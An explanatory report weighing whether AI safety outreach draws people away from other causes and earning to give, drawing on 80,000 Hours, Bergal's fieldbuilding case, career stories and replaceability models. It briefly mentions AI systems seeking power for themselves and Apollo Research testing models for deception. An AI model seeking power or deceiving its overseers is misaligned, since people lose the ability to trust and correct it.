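# Whether AI safety outreach backfires by drawing people away from other high-impact careers and earning to give

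## What AI safety outreach is and what it could draw people away from

AI safety is the field that aims to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice, says the most serious risks include AI systems that seek power for themselves, a few people gaining extreme power, and biological attacks that AI makes easier. Some people in the field do technical research on how models behave and how to control them. Others draft policy, test new models for dangerous abilities, or run the organisations where the researchers work. The field is small but has grown fast. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours' review of recruiting as a career, estimates that the field had a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025.

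General excitement about language models explains some of that growth, and deliberate recruitment explains much of the rest. AI safety outreach makes up most of what insiders call fieldbuilding or capacity-building. It includes courses, student groups, career advice, fellowships, events and media meant to bring people into work on risks from advanced AI. A student might discover the subject through a documentary-style video from the channel AI in Context, then join a reading group such as the one at Harvard, take an online course from BlueDot Impact, talk to an adviser at 80,000 Hours, and end up in MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes of this kind, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, and about 300 more in fellowships for other roles.

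The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, writes that her team gave away over $150 million in 2025, most of it with AI in mind. MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours are among its biggest grantees. The team also paid student group organisers until Kairos took that over in 2025. So much of the published writing on the value of outreach comes from people who run or fund it. They know the programmes well but also have reasons to judge them favourably.

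### Earning to give and direct work

Many people who respond to AI safety outreach would otherwise have done other work meant to do good. Early recruits often came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. EA members call broad problems such as global health, animal welfare and AI risk "cause areas", and a member who takes up AI safety is often passing over one of the others. Bergal thinks that many more people came through EA before 2023, and that newcomers now more commonly encounter AI safety directly. She gives no figures, but if she is right, the typical recruit today may have fewer charitable plans to give up.

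The two main ways to help a cause through a career are direct work, which means working on the problem oneself, and earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate a large part of the income. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* puts the usual share at 20–50% of salary and adds that the job should do no harm.

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer in Boston, earned to give for years at Google. In 80,000 Hours' illustration, he earns $250,000 and donates half, enough to pay nearly two nonprofit chief executives $65,000 each. By the end of 2022, he and his wife, Julia Wise, had given about $2 million over 13 years, half of it to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. That year he left Google for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which is developing wastewater monitoring to catch new pandemics early. The couple still donate, but much less, and they now expect most of the good they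 do to come from their work.

Marius Hobbhahn went straight into direct work. In his first week at university, in 2015, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines smarter than people. He studied machine learning up to doctoral level to prepare for AI safety work, and in 2022 he did safety research on the side with a grant. He paused his doctorate for MATS in early 2023, then founded Apollo Research to test AI models for deception. He told Bergal that Apollo would definitely not exist without MATS.

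That is a claim about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the outreach. Displacement also depends on the counterfactual, because it is the loss of work or donations that a person would have given another cause had outreach not changed their plans. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that as a student he expected to go into finance and came close to accepting a job at the trading firm Jane Street. A call with 80,000 Hours helped turn him towards AI safety. Charities lost a great deal of money if he would otherwise have donated half a trader's pay, but he mentions no plan to donate, so the displacement could have been large or zero.

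The effect of a career change also depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would otherwise have done the same work. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. Another surgeon would probably have taken the post, so her own contribution is fewer than a hundred lives. Similarly, when a nurse leaves a clinic for AI safety, a successor may carry on most of the nursing, which reduces the clinic's loss. The gain to AI safety is also smaller if another applicant would have filled the new post. Donations are harder to replace, because if an engineer who gives half her salary to charity leaves Google, her successor probably won't do the same.

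80,000 Hours now puts less weight on replaceability than it once did, because skilled posts often stay empty when a good candidate turns them down. When someone switches causes, the cause they leave therefore loses more than the surgeon example suggests, and the cause they join gains more.

### How career advice moved from donating to AI

When 80,000 Hours started in 2011, it led with earning to give. The idea was easy to remember, and journalists liked the controversy. The staff later regretted the emphasis. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* describes an EA conference in August 2014 where many attendees, supposedly the people who knew the organisation best, saw it mainly as an advocate of earning to give. In July 2015, 80,000 Hours (2015) tried to correct this impression with a straw poll of four staff members, who thought that only 10–20% of altruistic graduates open to any career should aim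 to earn to give in the long term. EA organisations were reporting that they lacked skilled people more than money, and Good Ventures, a foundation with billions to spend, would need people who could spend it well. The following month, Peter Hurford disagreed in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people…* (2015), tentatively suggesting a share nearer 50% and perhaps as high as 80%. AI has headed 80,000 Hours' list of the world's problems since 2016, and in 2025 the organisation shifted most of its effort to AI, though 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* still says that not everyone who wants to do good should work on it.

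80,000 Hours turned away from earning to give a year before it put AI first, and it recommended politics, research and entrepreneurship in general. So some of the people who gave up earning to give would have done so even if nobody had recruited for AI safety. 80,000 Hours also conceded in 2015 that the right share of people earning to give depends on the cause. Someone who puts global poverty first, and thinks cash transfers are among the best remedies, should want more than 10% of people to earn to give.

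Audiences have also tended to hear career advice as stronger than the advisers meant it, first with earning to give and then with AI. In early 2020, a staff member at 80,000 Hours informally polled several committed EA members and found that they thought the organisation valued AI careers two to five times as highly, relative to other work for the long-term future, as its staff did. *The career and the community* (2019) describes a different problem, in which talented recent graduates believed the slogan that direct work was "talent-constrained", could not find jobs at EA organisations, and became disillusioned with the movement. Displacement depends on the message people act on, so an adviser who sincerely recommends AI safety to a few suitable people can still unsettle others who were doing well in their existing work.

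### The worry about opportunity cost

Bergal thinks outreach is underrated, and she begins with what she calls the naive argument, that someone who gets an equally talented friend into direct work for life nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. This assumes that the friend would otherwise have done little of value. A commenter on the post asked whether Bergal had factored in the opportunity cost. The commenter could not see why someone with experience in public health, or with a decade of work feeding the homeless, should move to AI safety, and reported having met dozens of such people who seemed under pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills or interests.

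One commenter pointed out that AI safety needs operations staff, managers, recruiters and communicators as well as researchers. The commenter accepted that moving into AI safety makes no sense for some people, but said that talented people also stay away because they underrate themselves, and that messages about talent have to allow for both. Kairos, for instance, has tried to word its decision emails to nudge some applicants towards other options without discouraging those who might read too much into a rejection. Another commenter cited two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. This commenter thought that not everyone should switch, but that people who are able, adaptable and keen to do good should seriously consider it because the situation is an emergency.

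These replies are better on the question of skills than on what other fields lose. If AI safety can use managers and communicators, it can use more of the people who now run shelters and health programmes, which then have more to lose. The two doctors are evidence that a switch can go well, but nobody in the exchange estimated how much public health lost when they left, or how many others switched without success. The dozens of people the commenter described are weak evidence too, since they are one person's acquaintances and people who seem pressured may not leave. The two sides mainly disagree about how much more an hour of AI safety work is worth than an hour of the work left behind. Anyone who already believes in the emergency will put that ratio high, and the commenter evidently did not.

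### Smaller benefits, poor value and net harm

People who share the worry may conclude that outreach achieves less than it appears to, that the money would do more elsewhere, or that outreach makes the world worse. These are separate claims and need different evidence.

Almost everyone would agree that gross counts overstate the effect of outreach. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours cautiously assumes that the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join the field, which comes to nearly 100 additional people. 80,000 Hours has also had to lower its estimates of its own impact. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, asked some of its most valued recruits what they would have done without it, and estimated that its 2018 evaluation had overstated its impact on the careers it tracked by a factor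 of two. The staff admitted that they had also made mistakes in their estimates of opportunity cost, which probably made the programme look more cost-effective than it was.

Most of that discount is for people who would have entered AI safety anyway. Outreach neither benefits AI safety nor takes people from other causes in these cases, because they would have dropped their earlier plans regardless. Displacement is a further deduction, and in the BlueDot example it applies to the 100 careers, not the 1,000.

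The complaint about money is that a funder could do more good by spending it on something other than outreach. A million dollars for a fellowship might have gone to malaria nets, or to AI safety researchers who are already trained. The fellowship could do less good than either and still leave the world better off than if the money had not been spent. Its being a worse purchase would be a good reason to move the budget, but would not show that the fellowship hurt anyone.

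Outreach backfires only if its total losses, including displacement, exceed its gains. Bergal's list of possible harms includes misrepresenting the ideas to a wide public, alienating people who would have been sympathetic, and empowering individuals who make the field worse. Some commenters under her post fear that outreach also supplies staff to the companies racing to build more powerful AI. 80,000 Hours accepts that fieldbuilders may steer people into something less useful than their other options, but thinks this happens significantly less often than good outcomes, partly because people tend to notice when advice does not suit them. It bases this on what its staff have seen, and they acknowledge that people who never get involved are hard to survey. Even if such outcomes are rare, a few recruits who gave up very valuable plans could account for most of the loss.

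As a hypothetical example, if a course persuades ten people to leave global health for AI safety, each might do 10 units of good a year instead of the 4 they would have done in their old field. The organisers would report 100 units, but the net gain would be 60 after subtracting the 40 lost from global health. A funder who could buy 80 units elsewhere with the same money should do that, even though the course still does good. Assuming no other losses, the course would backfire only if the health work were worth more than 10 units a person, or if fewer than four of the ten found work in AI safety after leaving their old jobs.

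## How outreach can move people out of other work

Outreach seldom moves people as directly as in that example, where a course persuades ten people to leave health jobs. It may reach students before they have a job to leave, or lead a career adviser to recommend different work. It can also change which work people admire. Some people train for AI safety and never get a job in it, and some who used to recruit for other causes now recruit for AI safety. Outreach also attracts people whom no other cause would have attracted, which lowers the average loss to other causes per recruit.

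### One person changes plans

When Neel Nanda finished his maths degree at Cambridge in 2020, his obvious options were a job in quantitative finance, where he had enjoyed his summer internships, or a master's, since he was doing well at maths. He had also been reading about AI risk for years. 80,000 Hours, which presents his story as an example of what its advice can do, writes that he wanted to help but didn't know how, or whether he really wanted a career in it.

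His call with an adviser there, in his second year, made the work seem more real. He told Bergal for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that he came away thinking he had been too much of a perfectionist and should try things out. The adviser also put him in touch with researchers, some of whom he already knew but had never thought to contact. The pandemic then made a master's unappealing. Instead of taking the Jane Street job, he spent a year on internships at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, at DeepMind, and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He thinks his research that year achieved little, but it convinced him that he could get a job in the field. After Anthropic offered him one and he found a kind of research that suited him, he was very likely to stay.

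AI safety clearly gained from this. By the time Nanda was interviewed by Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours' podcast, he was 26, led a team at Google DeepMind and had mentored 50 junior researchers. The losses are harder to identify. Jane Street could hire another trader, and Nanda had no known plan to donate, so his case shows that outreach drew him away from a possible career in trading, but not that any charity lost money.

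A critic might say that Nanda's case doesn't prove nothing was lost, and there are hints that something was. Spending time with the EA group at Cambridge left him feeling that he ought to act on its ideas in his career. He was also sceptical of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a top moral priority, and came to AI safety because he thought it was a good way to save lives today. As a trader, someone with that motive might well have donated to global health. But that is a guess about his character, and people who mean to donate don't always do so.

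*Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, a post on the EA Forum, gives an example of how the choice can look different late in a career.

*Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact* is by someone who set out in March 2025 to move into reducing catastrophic risks and became operations director of MATS that June. A commenter replied that a 57-year-old with decades of knowledge of one industry seemed a perfect candidate for earning to give. A senior salary can fund large donations immediately, so other causes could lose more in donations per year from a switch at 57 than from Nanda's, but over far fewer years. Here too, nobody established how much the person would have donated.

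People can try a new career path before committing to it, which is the best reply to worries about individual switches. None of Nanda's internships committed him to the next, and he could have gone back to finance after any of them. This flexibility protects people with marketable skills better than it protects the causes they leave, because a charity can't hold a job open for a year while someone finds out whether they like AI research.

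### A career adviser narrows its focus

Outreach can also draw people away from other work when it comes from an organisation they trusted to compare causes for them. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for years, but until 2025 it still published plenty for readers who cared more about other causes. That year it decided to focus its new work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

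Staff at 80,000 Hours thought that AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, and that people could still influence how it went because the laws and norms were not yet settled. They also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else. 80,000 Hours has since changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%.

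The organisation kept its old articles and podcasts online and went ahead with a book version of its general career guide. It still lists jobs outside AI on its job board, but holds them to a higher standard. Its focus still includes work on pandemics and nuclear weapons where that would help the world cope with advanced AI. Its advisers already prioritised people interested in AI, so the articles and the podcast changed most.

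About 12 of the 38 main episodes of the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 focused on AI. The podcast team told readers of the organisation's announcement that it tentatively expected the share to rise to around 80% over the next two years. At the same output, that would leave about eight episodes a year for all other subjects, down from 26. The team accepted that this would limit its ability to motivate work on other problems. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that those problems would become more neglected because it would do little or no research into careers outside AI. The job board's staff also planned to spend less time looking for jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate.

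The change quickly affected student groups. An organiser at the University of Chicago wrote that the group had always asked people who finished its introductory course to apply to 80,000 Hours for advice. The organisers had presented this as help with any EA career. They had become uneasy about doing so even before the announcement, and would now probably stop. Another commenter thought sending an undecided student there would be a "bait and switch".

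Some critics thought that 80,000 Hours' new focus on AI could hurt AI safety too. A co-founder of Mieux Donner, a French organisation that promotes effective giving, found EA while looking for general advice on doing good, and was fairly sure he would have skipped a site about AI careers. He had since come to see catastrophic risks as a priority, and the largest share of his donations the previous year went to AI. 80,000 Hours' staff accepted that the new focus might shrink their audience, but hoped to reach others, such as older people who respond more to urgency.

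Another commenter said that a podcast episode about insects had greatly increased interest in their welfare, and guessed that the people who act on such episodes would rarely have put as much effort into AI safety. If so, when the team decides not to make such an episode, AI safety gains some staff time, but insect welfare loses the people the episode would have inspired. Most of that loss isn't strictly displacement, because those people had no existing plans for outreach to change, but it still counts in judging whether the new strategy does more harm than good.

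Defenders of the change pointed out that other organizations also give career advice. Probably Good covers many causes, Animal Advocacy Careers covers one, and new advisers can start up if enough people want them. A critic answered that small projects couldn't soon replace a reputation and search traffic built up over thirteen years. If both are right, the loss would be greatest in the first few years and shrink as other advisers grow.

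I find the argument from honesty stronger.

80,000 Hours already preferred AI before the change, so an undecided student could mistake its advice for neutral. A student who knows its view can discount the advice or go elsewhere. The change may therefore displace fewer of the people who would have resented being steered, though it also leaves other causes with less publicity.

Other critics accepted that AI was an emergency but wanted 80,000 Hours to set conditions for reversing its strategy. One suggested that it promise in advance to return to its broader work if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The organisation has said that it will look for signs that the strategy is going wrong but will set a fairly high threshold for changing it, and its announcement named no specific trigger. Its staff kept the strategy when they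 moved their forecast to a later date. That was reasonable, since a delay of a few years does little to weaken the argument for preparing. But without a written trigger, outsiders can't tell how long a delay would lead the organisation to change its strategy. A reversal would also come too late for some of the people who had already chosen a degree or left a job because of the earlier forecast.

### Status and social pressure

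People can change their plans without taking anyone's advice. Critics within EA say that the movement's best-known members join AI think tanks and brief officials, and that newcomers notice who gets the attention. In their account, organisers of local groups then rename their groups after AI and spend less time comparing causes. Members who work on factory farming or donate to malaria charities find fewer people to talk to about it, and some of them drift towards AI while others stop taking part.

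Reactions to 80,000 Hours' announcement show that people in other causes felt this. One commenter wrote that the announcement could feel like a kick in the teeth to those working in animal welfare and global health. Another welcomed the change as a response to fast AI progress but expected it to add to their dissatisfaction with how much attention and talent AI safety receives. The chief executive, Niel Bowerman, apologised for the hurt. He wrote that he had come to EA through global health himself and didn't want anyone in that field to feel bad about their work.

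People can feel hurt without changing careers, though, and can resist a good deal of pressure. A commenter on the same announcement thought they might be decent at AI safety and that working on it could be a good idea, but decided against it, partly because it would wreck their nerves. 80,000 Hours replied that this was one reason it doesn't recommend the work to everyone.

Arden Koehler, who runs the organisation's web programme, shares several of the critics' worries but denies that her colleagues have stopped asking what does the most good. She argues that any organisation has to aim at something more concrete than "the good". Hers used to aim at career changes in general and now focuses on careers that help AGI go well. She wants readers to learn how to think about impact as well as about AI, even if this makes the website more complicated and puts some people off. She fears that people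 will otherwise take any job with "AI safety" in its title without asking whether it helps.

Her critics reply that newcomers learn most from whatever an organisation puts first. They worry that if the best-known teacher of how to compare causes leads with its conclusion, nobody will teach the method. Koehler's answer is convincing about her team's motives but does less to address status. A student who sees AI at the top of the page, and the most admired people working on it, may conclude that other causes are for less able people, whatever the staff intended. Researchers could survey the same people over time to find out how often this changes a career.

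### People who train and do not get a post

People who leave other work for AI safety don't always end up working in it. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes its writer's full-time move into the field, which began in March 2025. The writer spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, which became discouraging. The post urges others in that position to find something useful to do and start doing it, if they have savings and can motivate themselves.

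Others have invested in degrees. In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a former software developer describes taking a master's and writing a thesis on how states could prepare for an AI crisis. Nobody in the faculty knew much about AI, so the developer had to find an outside expert to help assess the thesis. In *job diary* (2026), a doctoral student due to graduate in May 2026 wrote that finding work in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, was "super challenging". The student had come to see how much the research depends on engineering skill.

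These three accounts document lost time, but none describes leaving a charity or giving up large donations. Those losses could be large. An engineer who earns $250,000 and donates half, as in 80,000 Hours' illustration of earning to give, would donate about $73,000 less over seven months without a salary. If a clinic manager quit and spent the same seven months on applications, the clinic would lose her work until it found a successor, and AI safety would gain nothing. The accounts also can't show how common failure is, because frustrated applicants have more reason to write about their search than people who quietly went back to their old jobs.

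People who are repeatedly rejected for fellowships can still do influential work. When an applicant wrote in *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships* about being turned down everywhere, someone who advises decision-makers at large technology organisations replied that they had applied for every advertised fellowship for at least five years and never won one, but that politicians had cited their work in parliament twice in the previous year. Bergal says that many people, including some university students, start doing useful work less than a year after they first get involved. But her examples are people who succeeded, so they provide little evidence about how long the others kept trying.

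AI progress could make wasted training more common. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that half of the people who started seriously studying or working on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems at AI research. The commenter would already give less priority to recruiting beginners. Others replied that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the situation, and that beginners can use AI models to learn faster. The first commenter agreed that the worry applies much less to policy and communications.

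Another commenter proposed insuring people who leave a job to start an outreach project. If the project failed and they couldn't find decent work, a funder would pay them 2,000 to 5,000 a month for five years. The commenter expected few claims, since most people good enough to qualify could return to their old careers. The insurance would make leaving less frightening, but it wouldn't help the causes people left. It might increase displacement by encouraging more people to try.

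### Recruits who end up building more powerful AI

Many skills that suit someone to AI safety research also suit them to capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Several commenters raised this in 2023 on *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, a post comparing AI safety outreach with EA community building. One knew people who had gone through AI safety programmes, couldn't or wouldn't find a safety job, and went into capabilities work. Another had heard MATS participants joke that they would have to do the same.

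When a recruit leaves another cause for a job that speeds up AI progress, that cause loses as much as it would if the recruit had gone into AI safety work. But if faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, the new job also does harm, so outreach could do net harm rather than just less good.

The available figures suggest that most trained researchers don't move into capabilities work. A commenter on Bergal's post quoted an analysis of MATS alumni in which 49% were working or interning on alignment or AI control, 29% were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4% were in capabilities. Another commenter, writing as a member of MATS, gave a less favourable ratio from data that tracked alumni over time: eight in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. Both figures cover only people who got into a selective programme. Rejected applicants had fewer chances of a safety job and may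 have gone into capabilities more often.

At eight safety researchers to one capabilities researcher, the programme would do net harm only if a capabilities researcher did more than eight times as much damage as a safety researcher does good. The MATS commenter thought it would take perhaps a hundred new capabilities researchers, or at least ten, to cancel out one in safety. The 2023 post also put the number above ten. It estimated, with low confidence, that student groups add about one capabilities researcher for every twenty in safety, though a commenter thought the share in capabilities was higher.

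The usual argument for such a generous break-even point is that safety has far fewer people than capabilities research. Suppose the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 more people to each field. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. But the extra capabilities researchers may still bring powerful AI sooner, and a better ratio doesn't guarantee that the larger safety field will finish its work in time. The argument holds only if capabilities research is now so crowded that a few hundred more people hardly speed it up.

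Bergal makes that claim in reply to a commenter who blamed early outreach for much more. The commenter wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that if those companies count, outreach has probably done strong net harm so far. Bergal answered that anyone who counts the companies should also count the whole movement that worries about catastrophic AI. She thought that without the movement, the world would have faced the same risks a little later and less prepared. She added that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that new outreach can speed it up much less than early outreach did.

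Her last point matters most for deciding what to fund today, because new grants can't undo the founding of OpenAI. But some programmes are still safer than others. Another commenter, who found it plausible that past outreach had done net harm, expected some programmes to be very good and others very bad. For this commenter, the warning sign is that a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves.

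Safety work is also hard to separate from capabilities work. Nanda told Wiblin that safety work which doesn't advance capabilities is probably bad safety work, because safety work aims to make models do what people want, and companies can sell models that do. He would ask whether the work helps safety more than it helps progress in general. A job title or an employer's name is weak evidence of whether a recruit's work meets that standard. Seven of the people he mentored now work at major AI companies, which could be a gain or a loss for safety depending on what they do there.

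### Recruiters move too

Bergal's argument that recruiters multiply their own impact also implies that a cause loses more than one person's work when a recruiter leaves. If an organiser who inspires two students a year to work on animal welfare leaves to run an AI safety group, animal welfare loses the organiser and, until someone takes over, two recruits a year.

*AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* was written by someone who made this kind of move. After running an EA student group and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, they helped set up the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and an AI safety group at MIT. They then recommended that more resources go the same way, on the assumption that reducing catastrophic risk from AI is probably the most effective way to do good. Chana Messinger moved from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement as a whole, to 80,000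 Hours around the time it narrowed its focus. Staff can also change what they promote without changing employer. One member of the podcast team had loved covering invertebrate welfare and global health and was very sad to be doing less of it, but agreed with the decision.

Other people can take over some of this work. An organiser at another university told the Chicago group that its own introductory course now required career conversations with a mentor, using a worksheet borrowed from 80,000 Hours. The Centre for Effective Altruism said it would keep promoting EA's principles across causes and saw opportunities to fill some of the gaps. Bergal's own appeal for more recruiters is aimed mainly at people who already work in AI safety, whose moves take no one away from other causes.

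A volunteer with a worksheet still only partly replaces a professional adviser. These accounts come from the recruiters and the groups around them, so they can't show how many future staff or donors an animal charity or health programme missed out on.

### People whom other causes would not have reached

Much AI safety outreach now reaches people who have shown no interest in EA. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* reports that MIT's AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as its EA programmes, after similar publicity. Around two dozen students who had excelled in international competitions or had significant research experience took part in the AI safety programmes, and very few of them took part in the EA ones. It reports a similar pattern at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with somewhat lower ratios. A commenter at Carnegie Mellon saw little overlap in attendance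 between AI safety events and EA events there.

Their motives differ too. The writer's impression was that a large share of people working full-time on catastrophic AI risk, perhaps most, are not driven mainly by a wish to help everyone impartially. A student who finds AI fascinating or frightening may never have considered a career in malaria prevention.

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes coming to the field through outreach. She was a freelance web designer worried about AI's effect on her trade when a recommendation algorithm showed her AI in Context's video about a forecast called *AI 2027*. She has been trying to move into AI safety since late 2025 and has found it hard. If she succeeds, she will give up web design, which will be a loss to her clients but probably not to any charity.

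The MIT figures don't rule out the possibility that the AI programmes drew some students away from EA. Both recruited on the same campus, and some students who chose AI safety might have applied to the EA programme if it had been the only one. A fairer test would compare EA applications before and after an AI safety group opened. The figures also cover only applications, which come long before careers. One commenter pointed out that people who join EA often give it years of their time, and that nobody yet knew whether people who joined AI safety groups would be as committed.

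The writer also conceded that many of the people likely to have the most impact had come to EA before switching to AI. If that is still true, other causes may lose nothing from the typical recruit but a lot from a few exceptional ones. A count of where recruits came from would then miss most of the displacement.

Some recruits to AI safety may eventually help other causes. EA members run many of the AI safety groups, so newcomers encounter EA ideas, and the post's writer expected some to become sympathetic to them. For instance, an engineer who joined for the technical problems could end up donating to global health. But the writer named nobody who had done this.

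## How to calculate whether outreach gains more than it displaces

The calculation is easiest to follow for a single recruit. Let q be the chance that she gets a job in AI safety, and B the value she adds there beyond what the next-best candidate would have added. F is the value of what she does instead if she gets no such job. A is the value that her earlier path loses when she leaves it, after allowing for whoever replaces her. Then:

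Net effect = qB + (1 − q)F − A

The formula is the report's own simplification, and none of the writers discussed below uses it. Every term must cover the same number of years in the same unit. B or F can be negative, for instance if the recruit speeds up AI progress at a company. The formula leaves out what the outreach cost, because a programme can be a poor use of money without doing harm.

In the earlier example of ten people leaving health jobs for AI safety, B is 10 units a year and A is 4. If those who fail do nothing useful, F is 0 and the net effect is 10q − 4, so the break-even is still four successes in ten. But if they can immediately return to equally useful health work, F is 4 and the net effect is 6q, which is never negative. So a low success rate does much less damage when people can go back.

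Many of a programme's recruits may have given up nothing of value to another cause. Let G be the average gain per recruit, or the average of qB. Suppose that a share d of recruits leave other high-impact paths, with a loss of H each, and the rest give up nothing. H equals A − (1 − q)F, which allows for recruits who fail and return. The programme backfires only when dH exceeds G. If the average recruit adds $20,000 of value, and one in ten gives up something worth $100,000, the average loss from displacement is $10,000 per recruit and the programme still does good. It would backfire if more than one in five recruits gave up that much, or if the same one in ten gave up more than $200,000 each.

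This comparison should exclude people who would have entered AI safety anyway. Counting them as recruits inflates the benefit and the displacement in the same proportion, so that mistake can't by itself make a net loss look like a net gain.

### Why a gift is harder to replace than a worker

A depends heavily on whether the recruit would have given money or labour. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of Sophie, a graduate who can either work as a doctor for a charity on $50,000 a year or earn $150,000 elsewhere and donate two-thirds of it. If she would save ten lives a week as a charity doctor, and the charity's second choice would save nine, taking the charity job saves one extra life a week. If she turns down the lucrative job, someone else will take it, but that person will probably give little to charity, so charities would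 lose nearly all of the $100,000 a year she would have donated.

MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating as by working at a charity. Her donations would pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. Half of the good she would have done in the charity job would have happened without her, which doubles the advantage of donating. Multiplying 2 by 10 by 2 gives 40.

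That result depends on a very large gift. If Sophie gave $2,000 a year and nothing else changed, she would pay one twenty-fifth of a charity worker's salary, and her donations would do 0.8 times as much good as her charity job. Donating would match the job at $2,500 a year. Both figures rely on MacAskill's factor of ten, which assumes that a donor can find a much better charity than the one that offered her a job.

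Commenters argued about a similar assumption in *Debate*, an EA Forum discussion of whether enough EA members earn to give. One imagined a person who could either join an organisation or give an extra 10% of her pay to another that was ten times as cost-effective. If the first organisation's alternative hire would be 10% worse than her, giving would do ten times as much good as working there. Giving and working would do equal good if the two organisations were equally cost-effective. Another commenter broadly accepted the reasoning but wasn't sure that people donate to better organisations than they work for, since many think their own employer is the best and donate to it.

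When 80,000 Hours played down replaceability in 2015, it still described donations as "not at all replaceable" and direct work as "somewhat replaceable". This slightly overstates the contrast, because when a charity loses a donor, a large funder that already supports it may make up part of the shortfall. But that money then has to come from something else, and funders might not notice if many small donors stopped giving.

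80,000 Hours also apologised for sometimes oversimplifying replaceability. It had suggested that a person's direct impact in a job was typically near zero because someone else would do the work, and it feared this had put some people off useful jobs. The same mistake can make displacement look too small, since A is seldom zero even when the old employer eventually fills the post.

### How far ahead the first choice is

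B depends on how much better the successful candidate is than the next one, and so does A when someone leaves direct work. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) describes a simple model in which the next candidate is sometimes more than slightly worse, even in a crowded field.

The model simulates random applicants and compares the best two. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between them shrinks as more people apply and levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations, so the employer loses little when its first choice says no. If ability follows a log-normal distribution, in which most people are ordinary and a few are far better, a bigger pool has more good runners-up, which narrows the gap, but is also more likely to contain someone exceptional, which widens it. With the spread that 80,000 Hours chose, the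 gap grows as more people apply, but with a smaller spread it stays the same.

80,000 Hours was very unsure which distribution fits real jobs. Some evidence suggested that output is normally distributed even in complex work such as medicine, but 80,000 Hours suspected that the best people in creative work such as research differ a great deal in output. The weakest people may not apply, and the strongest may want a more senior job, which would narrow the gap between applicants. Employers also misjudge applicants, and when 80,000 Hours added these errors to the model, the real benefit of hiring the apparent first choice fell.

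Fierce competition for AI safety jobs makes q smaller, and B may be small for people who only just get in, but this doesn't show that recruits add nothing. In the log-normal version of the model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. If an employer hires ten people at once, each recruit displaces the eleventh candidate. A recruit who ranks tenth therefore adds very little, while one who ranks first adds more than she would in a round for one job. An outreach programme that finds one exceptional researcher may therefore do more good than one that fills many places with people slightly better than the candidates they displace.

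### What the second candidate does next

The person who loses the job to a recruit is still available to work elsewhere. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, an EA Forum post by someone working in policy, gives the example of a software developer who takes a job at Charity A. The next-best candidate goes to Charity B, which would otherwise have hired someone less skilled. That person goes to Charity C and replaces somebody who wasn't fully qualified. All three charities end up with a better developer because one person applied to the first.

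Suppose the four developers would do 100, 90, 80 and 70 units of good a year, whichever charity they worked for. Each of the three charities gains 10 units, so the total gain is 30. This equals the difference between the first and last developers, 100 − 70, because the middle two only move from one charity to another. Comparing the recruit with only the second candidate would give a gain of 10.

If the second developer were also worth 100 units, the first charity would gain nothing, but the other two would gain 20 and 10, so the total would still be 30. A commenter on the post argued that someone has no counterfactual impact if an equally good candidate could have replaced her, unless the work would otherwise have gone undone or she shows initiative that the other person wouldn't have. This is right about the first charity, but it omits the gains at the other two.

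*Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012), a thesis on replaceability, called such a chain of replacements the "Iteration Effect". The effect is hard to include in a calculation because nobody follows rejected candidates for long enough. The second candidate may go back to a technology company, which ends the chain after one step. She may spend months applying for similar jobs and produce nothing. Or she may take a job in global health, in which case the recruit's arrival in AI safety has sent a worker to one of the causes that outreach might have drawn people from. A participant in *Debate* found replacement arguments confusing partly because it "actually matters" what the person an employer would otherwise have hired goes on to do.

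The cause that loses a worker can also have a chain of vacancies. If a charity replaces its departed manager with someone from another charity, the second charity then has a vacancy, and this continues until someone comes in from outside the cause or a post stays empty. Comparing the manager only with her direct successor therefore understates A, just as comparing a recruit only with the runner-up understates B. Anyone who counts the chain in AI safety should also count it in the other cause.

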